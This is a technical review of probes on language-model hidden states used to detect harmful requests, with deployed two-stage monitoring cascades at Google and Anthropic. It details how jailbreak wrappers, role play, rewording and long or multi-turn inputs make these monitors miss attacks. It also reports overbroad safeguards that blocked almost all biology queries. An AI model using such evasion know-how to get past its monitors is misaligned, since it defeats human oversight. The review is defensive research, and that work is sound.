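Information about the source appears to overlap with information about harm, since removing the source information lowered accuracy rather than raising it. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the collections, accuracy on unseen collections fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effect of removing the source directions varied widely, from a gain of 21 points on LLMail to a loss of 34 on another set of planted instructions. Six other remedies, including reweighting the data and training against a classifier that guesses the source, improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

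### When the label depends on a rule

The compliance audit is a stricter test, because whether a case breaks a rule depends on both the case and the rule. Sadhu and colleagues changed the rule and refitted both their probe and a word-count classifier each time. The table gives AUROC averaged over 20 areas of regulation.

| Text given to the detector | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and case | 0.952 | 0.896 |
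| Case only | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Another rule from the same area, and case | 0.955 | – |
| Rule from a different area, and case | 0.955 | – |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 |

The probe did as well with the wrong rule or no rule as with the right one, so it must have been detecting whether a case sounds like a violation. Tone seems to be a large part of what it detected, since a direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews averaged 0.914 on the same cases.

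The probe picked up something beyond surface features. After Sadhu and colleagues removed what vocabulary, sentiment, length and a measure of word variety could predict, its AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions put through the same procedure.

Most of these cases have the same label whatever rule accompanies them, so a detector can classify them without using the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a set in which neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the label. In one example, the rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance, and the account in the case holds $2,500.

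| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | compliant | violation |

A detector that only adds a score for the rule to a score for the case can't classify all four combinations correctly. If the two rules contribute A₁ and A₂ and the two cases contribute B₁ and B₂, the violations score A₁ + B₁ and A₂ + B₂, and the compliant combinations score A₁ + B₂ and A₂ + B₁. Both pairs have the same total, so the violations can't both be above the threshold while the compliant combinations are both below it. A linear probe can succeed only if the language model has already combined the rule and the case in the hidden state.

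On 200 such sets of four, word counts scored exactly 0.500, as the design guarantees. The original probe scored 0.50 to 0.54 on three models. The best probe trained on the new data, a small network on Qwen3-8B, reached 0.670. Guard models, including one that accepts the rule as a custom policy, did no better than the original probe. A Llama-3.1-8B model scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single word, and 0.849 on a sample of the same questions when it could reason step by step.

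The last result shows that the questions can be answered, though the model used far more computation. It also suggests that the information may not be present at the last token of the text, in which case another linear classifier wouldn't help. Recognising a plain harmful request probably requires less reasoning than comparing account limits. But some judgements about harm also depend on combining facts, such as a request to break into a computer system and whether the person asking has permission to test it.

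### Controls for a credible result

A study that claims to detect harm, and not just wording, needs several controls:

- Matched pairs in both training and test data. Each harmful prompt needs a harmless partner with the same sentence form, length and closing punctuation, and with similar vocabulary. Rewriting tests should rephrase the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones.
- A word-count baseline with the same training and test data as the probe. On DynaBench, one of the compliance benchmarks in the audit, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.982 when Sadhu and colleagues trained and tested them within the test set. When they trained on the benchmark's separate training set, F1 was only 0.51 to 0.61.
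- Random directions that go through the same selection steps. In the audit, choosing the best of 17 layers raised the average AUROC of a random direction to 0.71, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a probe that chooses its layer this way.
- New sources for both classes, leaving out similar collections together. Researchers should report AUROC and the catch rate at a threshold chosen on separate data.
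- Hard benign prompts, tested alongside harmful prompts with similar vocabulary. The audit's probe flagged 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts and its word-count baseline flagged 41%, compared with 1% for WildGuard. The probe and the baseline had trained on compliance cases, so part of their false-alarm rate may reflect a threshold unsuited to short questions.

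## Case analysis: harmful requests wrapped in other text

A wrapped request is a harmful request embedded in role play, fiction or other text meant to stop the model from refusing. Probes trained only on plain requests miss many wrapped ones when applied to the final prompt token. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) showed this on three chat models by testing the same requests with and without wrappers. The paper proposes that signs of harm are detectable earlier in the prompt but fade by the last token. The misses are clear, but the evidence for this explanation lacks an important control.

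### How SafeSwitch uses its probes

Doda's probes copy those of SafeSwitch, the system in which Han and colleagues multiply the estimated probability that an instruction is harmful by the estimated probability that the model will comply. An earlier version of their paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), describes what the system does with the product P:

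next-token probabilities = softmax((T + R)h) if P > 0.5, and softmax(Th) otherwise

Here h is the last hidden state, T is the model's output layer, and R is the refusal head, a set of extra weights that makes refusals more likely.

The refusal head does too much damage to leave on permanently. On Llama-3.1-8B, leaving it on cut compliance with SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests from 58.1% to 2.3%, but also lowered the score on a test of harmless requests that look harmful from 73.5 to 36.5. When the probes controlled whether the head was on, compliance was 6.6% and the score was 62.5.

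The switch multiplies the two probes' probabilities, so it fails if the instruction probe misses the request. An instruction score of 0.17 keeps the product at or below 0.17 even if the compliance probe outputs 1. The refusal head then stays off, and only the model's own safety training can produce a refusal. Han and colleagues had already noticed misses when a prompt hid a harmful query among harmless ones.

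The SafeSwitch probes have a layer of 64 hidden units, so they are not strictly linear. The hidden layer probably makes little difference, since a linear version that predicted harmful replies directly had an F1 score of 84.2, compared with 85.4 for the 64-unit version.

### The same requests with and without a wrapper

Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalent probes for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The plain test prompts were SORRY-Bench requests that the probes had not been trained on. Doda placed these requests in HarmBench jailbreak templates to make 900 wrapped prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

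| Model | Plain requests | Wrapped requests | Wrapped requests missed | Harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 250 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 118 | 32.5 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 328 | 36.0 |

The same probes caught 96% to 100% of plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests are not the cause. This is far better transfer than Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because of the training data. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each harmful training prompt, keeping the same sentence structure, so sentence form alone could not separate the classes.

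Doda argues that a lower threshold would not solve the problem, since it would flag even more of XSTest. The table partly supports this. By the limits in the previous section, the AUROC for wrapped requests against XSTest is at most 0.94 for Llama, 0.96 for Mistral and 0.87 for OLMo3. No threshold can therefore separate the two groups completely, though another might give a better balance than 0.5.

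### What the probe can and cannot see

Widening the probe does not reliably improve detection of wrapped requests. When Doda increased the number of hidden units from 64 to 1,024, the catch rate on these requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% for Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3. Mistral's rate ranged from 83.1% to 91.9% at intermediate widths, so differences of a few points may reflect variation between training runs. A wider probe can use more directions in hidden-state space, but training on plain requests does not favor the directions that matter for wrapped ones.

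Each hidden unit starts by computing a weighted sum of the hidden state. If a change to the hidden state is at right angles to all 64 weight vectors, the probe's score stays the same. For any direction d, the share that the probe can see is

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the part of d that lies in the space spanned by the weight vectors. If a probe used only the first entry of a two-entry hidden state, for example, it would see 9/25 = 36% of the direction (3, 4).

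Doda computed this share for several differences between average hidden states. The last row gives the expected share for a random direction, which is 64/4,096 in these models.

| Direction | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful minus benign training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Caught minus missed wrapped requests | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Missed wrapped requests minus benign training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
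| Random direction | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Missed requests thus differ from benign prompts mostly in ways that the probe can't measure. But measuring a small share of the difference can be enough for detection, since the probe measures only 9% to 13% of the direction between harmful and benign training prompts and still catches about 95% of plain requests.

The comparison is also partly circular. A missed request is by definition one that the probe scores like a benign prompt, so the averages for missed requests and benign prompts are likely to look similar within the space the probe uses. This selection also helps explain why the direction from missed to caught requests lies close to the training direction in that space (cosines of 0.68 to 0.78). The geometry describes the misses accurately, but it doesn't show what caused them. A fairer measurement would use the average of all wrapped requests,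 caught or missed.

### Scores before the last token

Doda next applied the same probe to every token of the missed prompts. When the wrapper left the original request's tokens unchanged, Doda could compare the highest score within the request with the score at the final prompt token.

| Model | Missed prompts with a located request | Highest score within the request | Score at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
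| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 of 250 (35%) | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 65 of 118 (55%) | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 127 of 328 (39%) | 0.946 | 0.121 |

The probe flagged every located request at some token within the request but missed all of them at the final token of the text. Scores did not fall this way for plain requests, which averaged 0.89 to 0.996 at the final token. Doda concludes that the probe fails because of the position it reads, since the evidence appears at the request and is no longer exposed at the final token.

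The requests located by matching tokens may not be typical of the 696 misses across the three models. They make up only 40% of those misses, and matching works only when the wrapper leaves the request intact. If a wrapper rewrites or disguises the request, the harm may be hard to detect at any token.

A more serious problem with the high scores is that taking the maximum over all tokens flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every wrapped prompt. On Llama, the average maximum for XSTest was 0.998, the same figure as for the located harmful requests. The probe was trained only on final prompt tokens, so its scores on other tokens may be high for reasons unrelated to harm.

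The XSTest result could have a trivial cause. The template tokens before the user's message have the same hidden states in every prompt, so if the maximum includes them and even one scores above 0.5, every prompt would be flagged regardless of what the request says. Taking the maximum over only the user's own words would show whether this is the cause.

### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

Doda's experiment has no harmless requests in the same wrappers. Adding them would give four groups: plain harmful, wrapped harmful, plain harmless and wrapped harmless requests. The probe should then score both the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt in every group.

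If the probe detects harm within the wrapper, harmful requests should score higher than harmless ones at the end of the request. Scores on the text before the request can't distinguish the two versions, because the hidden states there are identical. At the final prompt token, the wrapper might lower every score by a similar amount. Harmful requests would then still rank higher, and a new threshold would separate them from harmless ones. If the two groups' scores overlapped there, the next step would be to train a new probe on wrapped pairs of harmful and harmless requests. If the new probe separated them, that would mean the final hidden state still contains the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probe uses.

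The harmful and harmless requests should also end in the same token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how far prompts lay along a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and found that the identity of that token explained the results in 71 of 75 training runs. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) suits such a test because it includes harmless goals and varies the framing while keeping the goal fixed.

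Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, ran the four-group comparison with a different kind of detector. They inserted a few fixed vectors into the system part of the prompt, measured how much attention the final position paid to them, and turned the measurements into a harmfulness score with an ensemble of decision trees. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals and five families of wrappers. Write μ_HW for a group's average score, where H is 1 for harmful goals and W is 1 for wrapped ones. The interaction

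(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) − (μ₀₁ − μ₀₀)

is zero if wrapping changes harmful and harmless scores equally. On Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.257, with a 95% interval from −0.359 to −0.158. Together with the average effects in the paper, this means that wrapping lowered the scores of harmful goals by about 0.22 and raised those of harmless goals by about 0.03. AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. The wrappers did more than shift every score, but much of the ranking survived.

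This detector missed successful attacks more often than failed ones. Wrapping raised the share of harmful goals that produced a harmful reply from 5% to 27%. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 42.5% of the failed attacks and only 14.8% of the successful ones. Successful attacks still scored lower after Luo and colleagues corrected for the system text's smaller share of attention, so attention dilution was not responsible. Doda did not measure replies, so it is unknown how many of the 696 missed prompts would have led to harm.

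### The request and the start of the answer

Hidden states give a similar picture. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, keeping its topic and grammatical form, and put both in four role-play wrappers. Let r be the difference between the average harmful and harmless hidden states for plain requests, and δ the same difference for wrapped ones. They measured how much of the plain difference remained:

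ρ = (δ·r) / ‖r‖²

A ρ of 1 means that the difference along r is as large as before. For AdvBench requests that the models refused when plain but not when wrapped, ρ in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request's tokens and 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the answer. When the models still refused the wrapped request, ρ at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

This supports Doda's account better than the maximum scores do, because the harmless counterparts were in the same wrappers. However, ρ compares group averages and does not measure the spread around them. If ρ were 0.8 but the wrapper doubled the spread within each group, the separation d′ along r would fall to 40% of its original value. For Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts also had a system message that the wrapped ones lacked, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

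The causal mask guarantees part of the result, because instructions after the request can't change the request's hidden states, whereas the template tokens can attend to those instructions. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the difference lost through wrapping back to the states at the template tokens, refusals rose to 100% at the best settings, although they built and tested these edits on the same requests. The difference lost at the end of the prompt may therefore reflect refusal as much as harm, as the earlier experiments on the two directions suggest.

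### Hidden Markov models over the token states

Since neither the last token nor the maximum worked well, Doda tried modeling the whole sequence. Principal component analysis first reduced each token's hidden state to 64 numbers, zₜ, keeping the directions with the most variation. Doda then trained two hidden Markov models on these sequences, one using plain harmful prompts and the other using benign ones.

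A hidden Markov model treats each token as coming from one of a few unobserved modes. Doda used two modes, each with its own average and its own spread in every dimension. The probability density of a sequence is

p(z₁, …, z_T) = Σ π(k₁) f(z₁ | k₁) ∏ₜ₌₂ A(kₜ₋₁, kₜ) f(zₜ | kₜ)

where the sum covers every possible sequence of modes k₁, …, k_T. Here π gives the probability of starting in each mode, A the probability of moving from one to another, and f the normal density of zₜ within a mode. The detector's score compares the two models and divides by the length of the user's text:

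s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

Doda chose the threshold on the plain training prompts alone. The results are percentages.

| Result | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped requests caught | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Final-token misses recovered | 94.4 | 89.8 | 94.5 |
| XSTest false alarms | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

The detector beats the final-token probe in both respects on all three models. But the wrapped prompts are long and elaborate, while XSTest consists of short questions, so a detector of long role-play text could produce the same table. Within XSTest, longer prompts tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. The results also don't show how often the detector catches harmful requests that have no wrapper.

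Likelihood ratios can be misleading on text unlike either training set. For example, if both classes average 0 in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for harmful prompts and 1 for benign ones, a token at 1 contributes −0.03 to the log ratio and a token at 5 contributes +3.64. Any sufficiently unusual token therefore counts as evidence of harm, whatever makes it unusual. Testing a harmless story in the same wrapper would show whether this happens in practice.

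It is also unclear whether token order matters. If shuffling the zₜ left the scores almost unchanged, the detector would mainly be measuring which kinds of hidden state occur, and a probe on their average might work as well. Doda did not compare the detector with a probe trained on averaged states. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe on averaged token embeddings beat a sequence model, with an AUROC of 1.0 on all three test sets. The perfect scores suggest that those tests were easy, but they also show why a sequence model should be compared with a simple baseline. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) proposes a different sequence signal, the change from token to token in next-word uncertainty, measured at a middle layer.

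Doda presents the hidden Markov models as a diagnostic tool, not a defence, and warns against treating their modes as real safety mechanisms in the language model. Doda also calls for tests with length-controlled prompts and with attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Training on wrapped requests and reading elsewhere

Probes can do better if their training data include wrapped requests. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained linear probes on 3,600 prompts from a dataset that includes attack-enhanced requests. The probes reached 76% accuracy in early layers and 93% in later ones. The 400 validation prompts came from the same dataset, so the results don't show that the probes would recognise new kinds of wrapper.

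HERALD, the last-token detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, scored an F1 of 95.8 on the jailbreak collection WildJailbreak with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.4 and 90.8 for two simpler probes, so the last token can be useful for wrapped requests. HERALD was trained on WildGuardMix, which contains more than plain requests, so some of Doda's misses may come from the training data rather than the choice of token. The paper attributes its result to jailbreaks that reveal their intent gradually through the prompt, but a score that rises from layer to layer at one token isn't evidence of that.

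The effect of wrapping also depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, but rewording and code disguises suppressed it in Chua and colleagues' tests. In those tests, harmfulness often became detectable again once the model started writing. Replies to persona and reworded prompts resembled ordinary harmful replies along both the harmfulness and refusal directions, while replies to code-disguised prompts showed a weaker signal. A detector applied to the reply tokens can catch requests that a prompt probe misses, but the model may already have written part of a harmful answer.

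Masked diffusion language models fill in a reply over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. They compute hidden states for the reply's positions before producing any of its words, so a detector can use those states before there is any reply text. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a linear probe on the prompt did well on plain requests and on those reworded by an automated attacker, but missed some other disguised requests. The paper uses the states at the empty reply positions to catch some of the requests that the prompt probe missed.

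## Probes in deployed systems: long inputs, false alarms and cost

Unlike standard test sets, real traffic is nearly all harmless and includes some prompts that are hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Developers who built probes for these conditions found that averaging over all tokens misses harmful requests in very long inputs, while rules based on a maximum score can flag too much harmless text. They mostly use probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious messages to a larger model.

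### Attacks inside very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the model accepts about a million tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers combined short harmful requests with whole codebases, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last codebase. They built harmless long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in a similar way from ordinary coding requests.

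The table gives error rates in percent, with thresholds chosen on short prompts.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 1.05 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.01 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 0.3 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 0.6 |
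| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 1.12 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.06 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 0.3 |

The detectors perform similarly on short prompts but very differently on long ones. The mean probe flagged 0.87% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the harmless long prompts, so the harmful request barely affected its output, which is the dilution the theory predicts.

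The first two rows compare aggregation rules most directly, because both probes train on averaged hidden states and differ only in how they score new texts. Switching from the mean to the moving average eliminated almost all the misses but raised false alarms on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. The moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8% for the mean.

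Learned attention alone did not solve the problem of long inputs. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although the paper describes it as flagging too much on long inputs. The probe with 20 maxima learned 20 ways of scoring a token, took the highest score under each, and added them up. It caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Results for some maximum-based probes varied widely between training runs, so the 82% may not be typical.

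Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window attention probe for further experiments. It first passes each hidden state through a small network, so it is not linear. Ten attention heads then each compute a weighted average within every window of ten tokens:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here j runs over the ten tokens ending at position t, vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its attention weight. The probe's final score is that of the highest-scoring window. Softmax divides every αⱼ by the same total over the whole prompt, and this total cancels in the fraction. Extra text elsewhere in the prompt therefore can't dilute a harmful window's score, though it adds windows that could raise a false alarm.

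Nearly all the miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. If so, the difference between 3.03% and 1.73% is only three prompts, though the gap between these probes and the mean is much larger and not in doubt.

An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling-window design but cost 22 times as much to train. Most of the difficulty was memory. If each hidden state has 4,096 entries of two bytes, one layer's states for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. A probe that reads only the last token's state, or the average of all the states, needs one vector of about 8 kilobytes per prompt. The language model would still have to process the long training prompts, but the probe would be easy to train.

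The main results do not include a plain last-token probe, so they don't show how well one would detect a request buried in a million tokens of code. The selected probe handled long inputs but missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same prompts, respectively.

### Reading an appended question

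In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a different way to use the last token. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. One probe read the last token of a question about biological harm appended to each prompt, and the others used the mean and the moving average.

The researchers compared the probes with separate classifiers built from smaller language models. They measured performance with log-space AUROC, which puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, here from 0.1% to 10%. Rates between 0.1% and 1% therefore make up half of the scale, compared with less than a hundredth in ordinary AUROC.

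The moving-average and appended-question probes performed about equally well. Their performance fell between that of two classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the harmful signal in long inputs, as in the Gemini experiments.

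The appended question makes every input end with the same token and can prompt the model to gather evidence of harm there. The experiment did not test a neutral closing phrase, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the question itself.

The largest model has to do extra computation to process the added question. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put this at about 3% of the computation needed to run the main model, compared with 0.1% for the other probes, but these figures are only illustrative because the real ones are confidential. The question can also delay the start of the reply. A system that screens for several dangers might need a separate question for each, or a more general one that might work less well.

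They trace the idea of reading hidden states at a consistent position to earlier work at Anthropic. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons. Some detectors used hidden states directly, and others used features, which are the outputs of a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set.

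Bricken and colleagues compared detectors that used the last token with detectors that used the maximum over the whole prompt. The maximum did better on synthetic prompts, and the last token did better on prompts written by people. They suggest that the maximum may have overfitted the synthetic training data because it supplied about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They also found that detectors worked better when the training texts marked the human's and assistant's turns in the same way as the language model's own training data. Both results suggest that the format of the input matters, but they support the claim about consistent positions only indirectly, because neither isolates the effect of always reading the same token. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

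### Why rare harm calls for two stages

Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. A million prompts then produce these results:

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 (0.9%) are correct. If the system refused every flagged prompt, it would refuse 111 harmless prompts for each harmful one. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 98.9% of the same probe's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in the real traffic, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

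McKenzie and colleagues tested probes and language models on conversations from new sources. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

A cascade refuses fewer harmless prompts because it sends flagged prompts to a larger model instead of refusing them immediately. In the example, the larger model would check 10,089 prompts instead of a million. If it confirmed 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, the system would refuse about 86 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so nearly half of its refusals would be correct. This assumes that the larger model is as accurate on flagged prompts as on others, but harmless prompts that the probe wrongly flags may also be difficult for the larger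 model.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the total. With a second stage as large as the main model and f = 5%, the moving-average probe gives a total of 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The appended-question probe gives 8%. This is why the moving average was the better first stage even though the two probes were about equally accurate. It cut costs by more than a factor of ten with little loss in performance.

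The developers differ on which prompts to send to the larger model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues send every prompt whose probe score is above a threshold and treat the rest as harmless, so the second stage can't correct a miss by the probe. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. They accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the prompts in between to Gemini. Deferring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. Beyond a certain point, deferring more prompts made the results worse.

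McKenzie and colleagues send the prompts with scores closest to the median to a second detector and average the two detectors' scores. Choosing prompts near the median suits their test data, half of which are high-stakes, because the median falls between the two classes. In traffic with one harmful prompt in 10,000, the prompts near the median would be ordinary harmless ones, and checking them would achieve little.

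A cascade can outperform its second stage if the two detectors make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a weaker language model improved on the probe alone. Someone who tries to evade a probe may succeed much more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, checks the conversation as the model writes its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained its linear probe on hidden states from every layer, joined into one long vector per token. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. In deployment, they use a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number.

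Training such a probe raises a difficulty because the label covers the whole conversation. Two conversations may begin identically and differ in whether they later become harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though nothing harmful had happened yet. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

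where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

For example, suppose a conversation has a score of −4 near the start and +4 near the end. If the conversation is harmful, equal weights give an average loss of about 2.0, almost entirely because of the low score at the start. The weighted loss is only 0.02, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the conversation is harmless, equal weights also give about 2.0, but the weighted loss is 4.0. One confident false alarm therefore raises the loss almost as much as if the whole conversation had scored +4. This matches deployment, where a single flag can stop the reply.

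Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and beat a classifier about a third of that size. Smoothing and loss weighting each improved the result, and using both worked best. Using fewer layers made it worse. The probe also flagged more harmless science requests than the classifiers did. This weakness can have little effect on the overall false-alarm rate because few ordinary conversations concern such topics.

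Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, which is consistent with the probe and the Haiku classifier making different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the test data, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

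In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. For those, the system bases its decision on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares this system with earlier versions. A serious weakness is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
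|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe made the cascade about eight times cheaper. The small classifier had screened all traffic, which accounted for about 77% of the cost, and sent about 10% of it on to the large classifier. The probe costs almost nothing to run and sent on only 5.5% of traffic. Those two changes alone would leave roughly 0.23 × 0.55 = 13% of the original cost, which agrees with the reported saving.

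The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous cascade's rate, the expected number was 1.7, and testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time by chance. The result is therefore compatible with either better protection or no change.

The final system had a slightly higher refusal rate than the cascade without a probe, at 0.050% against 0.036%. The two systems guarded different models, so the probe may not be the cause. The final system's rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a less technical account, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful,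 at least four-fifths of these refusals would still be false alarms.

### False alarms in technical conversations

The segment-level probe of He and colleagues flags text only when several windows score high, which is meant to reduce false alarms on harmless scientific text. On Anthropic's weapons-related tests, it raised the catch rate at 1% false alarms by 35.55% relative to earlier probes that score text as it is written. It also raised AUROC from 0.974 to about 0.982, removing 31.2% of the gap to a perfect score.

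Most of the gain came from averaging the eight highest-scoring windows. Penalizing uneven scores in harmless training texts added only 0.5 to 0.7 points of log-space AUROC on chemical-weapons data, which is within the variation between training runs. Also applying the penalty to harmful texts removed the benefit, probably because a real attack may contain separate harmful passages with ordinary text between them.

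Where in a layer the probe gets its input mattered at least as much as the aggregation rule. On the chemical-weapons data, using the output of the feed-forward step instead of the residual stream raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points, depending on the model. The segment-level probe outperformed the probe design from Constitutional Classifiers++ by 1.6 to 7.9 points. Comparing aggregation rules only on the residual stream can therefore miss a larger improvement.

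The benefit was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, at 0.3 to 1.1 points. These texts averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons data, so there was less room for evidence to accumulate. He and colleagues also report that long expert conversations remain difficult. A scientist who discusses pathogens for many turns can produce high scores in many windows, which is the pattern the probe flags as harmful.

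### Probes in current products

Google and Anthropic both report using probes in their products. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google deployed against cyber misuse in Gemini, but do not specify which design Google uses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a trained language model. The verdicts of the probe and the model together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

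The probe's first task here is to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising harm. A probe that flags every discussion of software vulnerabilities may detect harm poorly but still be a useful first stage if the second model can distinguish attack from defence. The system card does not specify which tokens the probe uses or how it combines them.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful requests. Its post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards describes setting the threshold with a safety margin, so that a request must look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

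According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. It later rewrote the rules that define dangerous content, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology queries sent to the other model by about 85%. The post does not mention probes, but a probe trained on the original labels would have learned the same overly broad definition of harm, whichever token it used.
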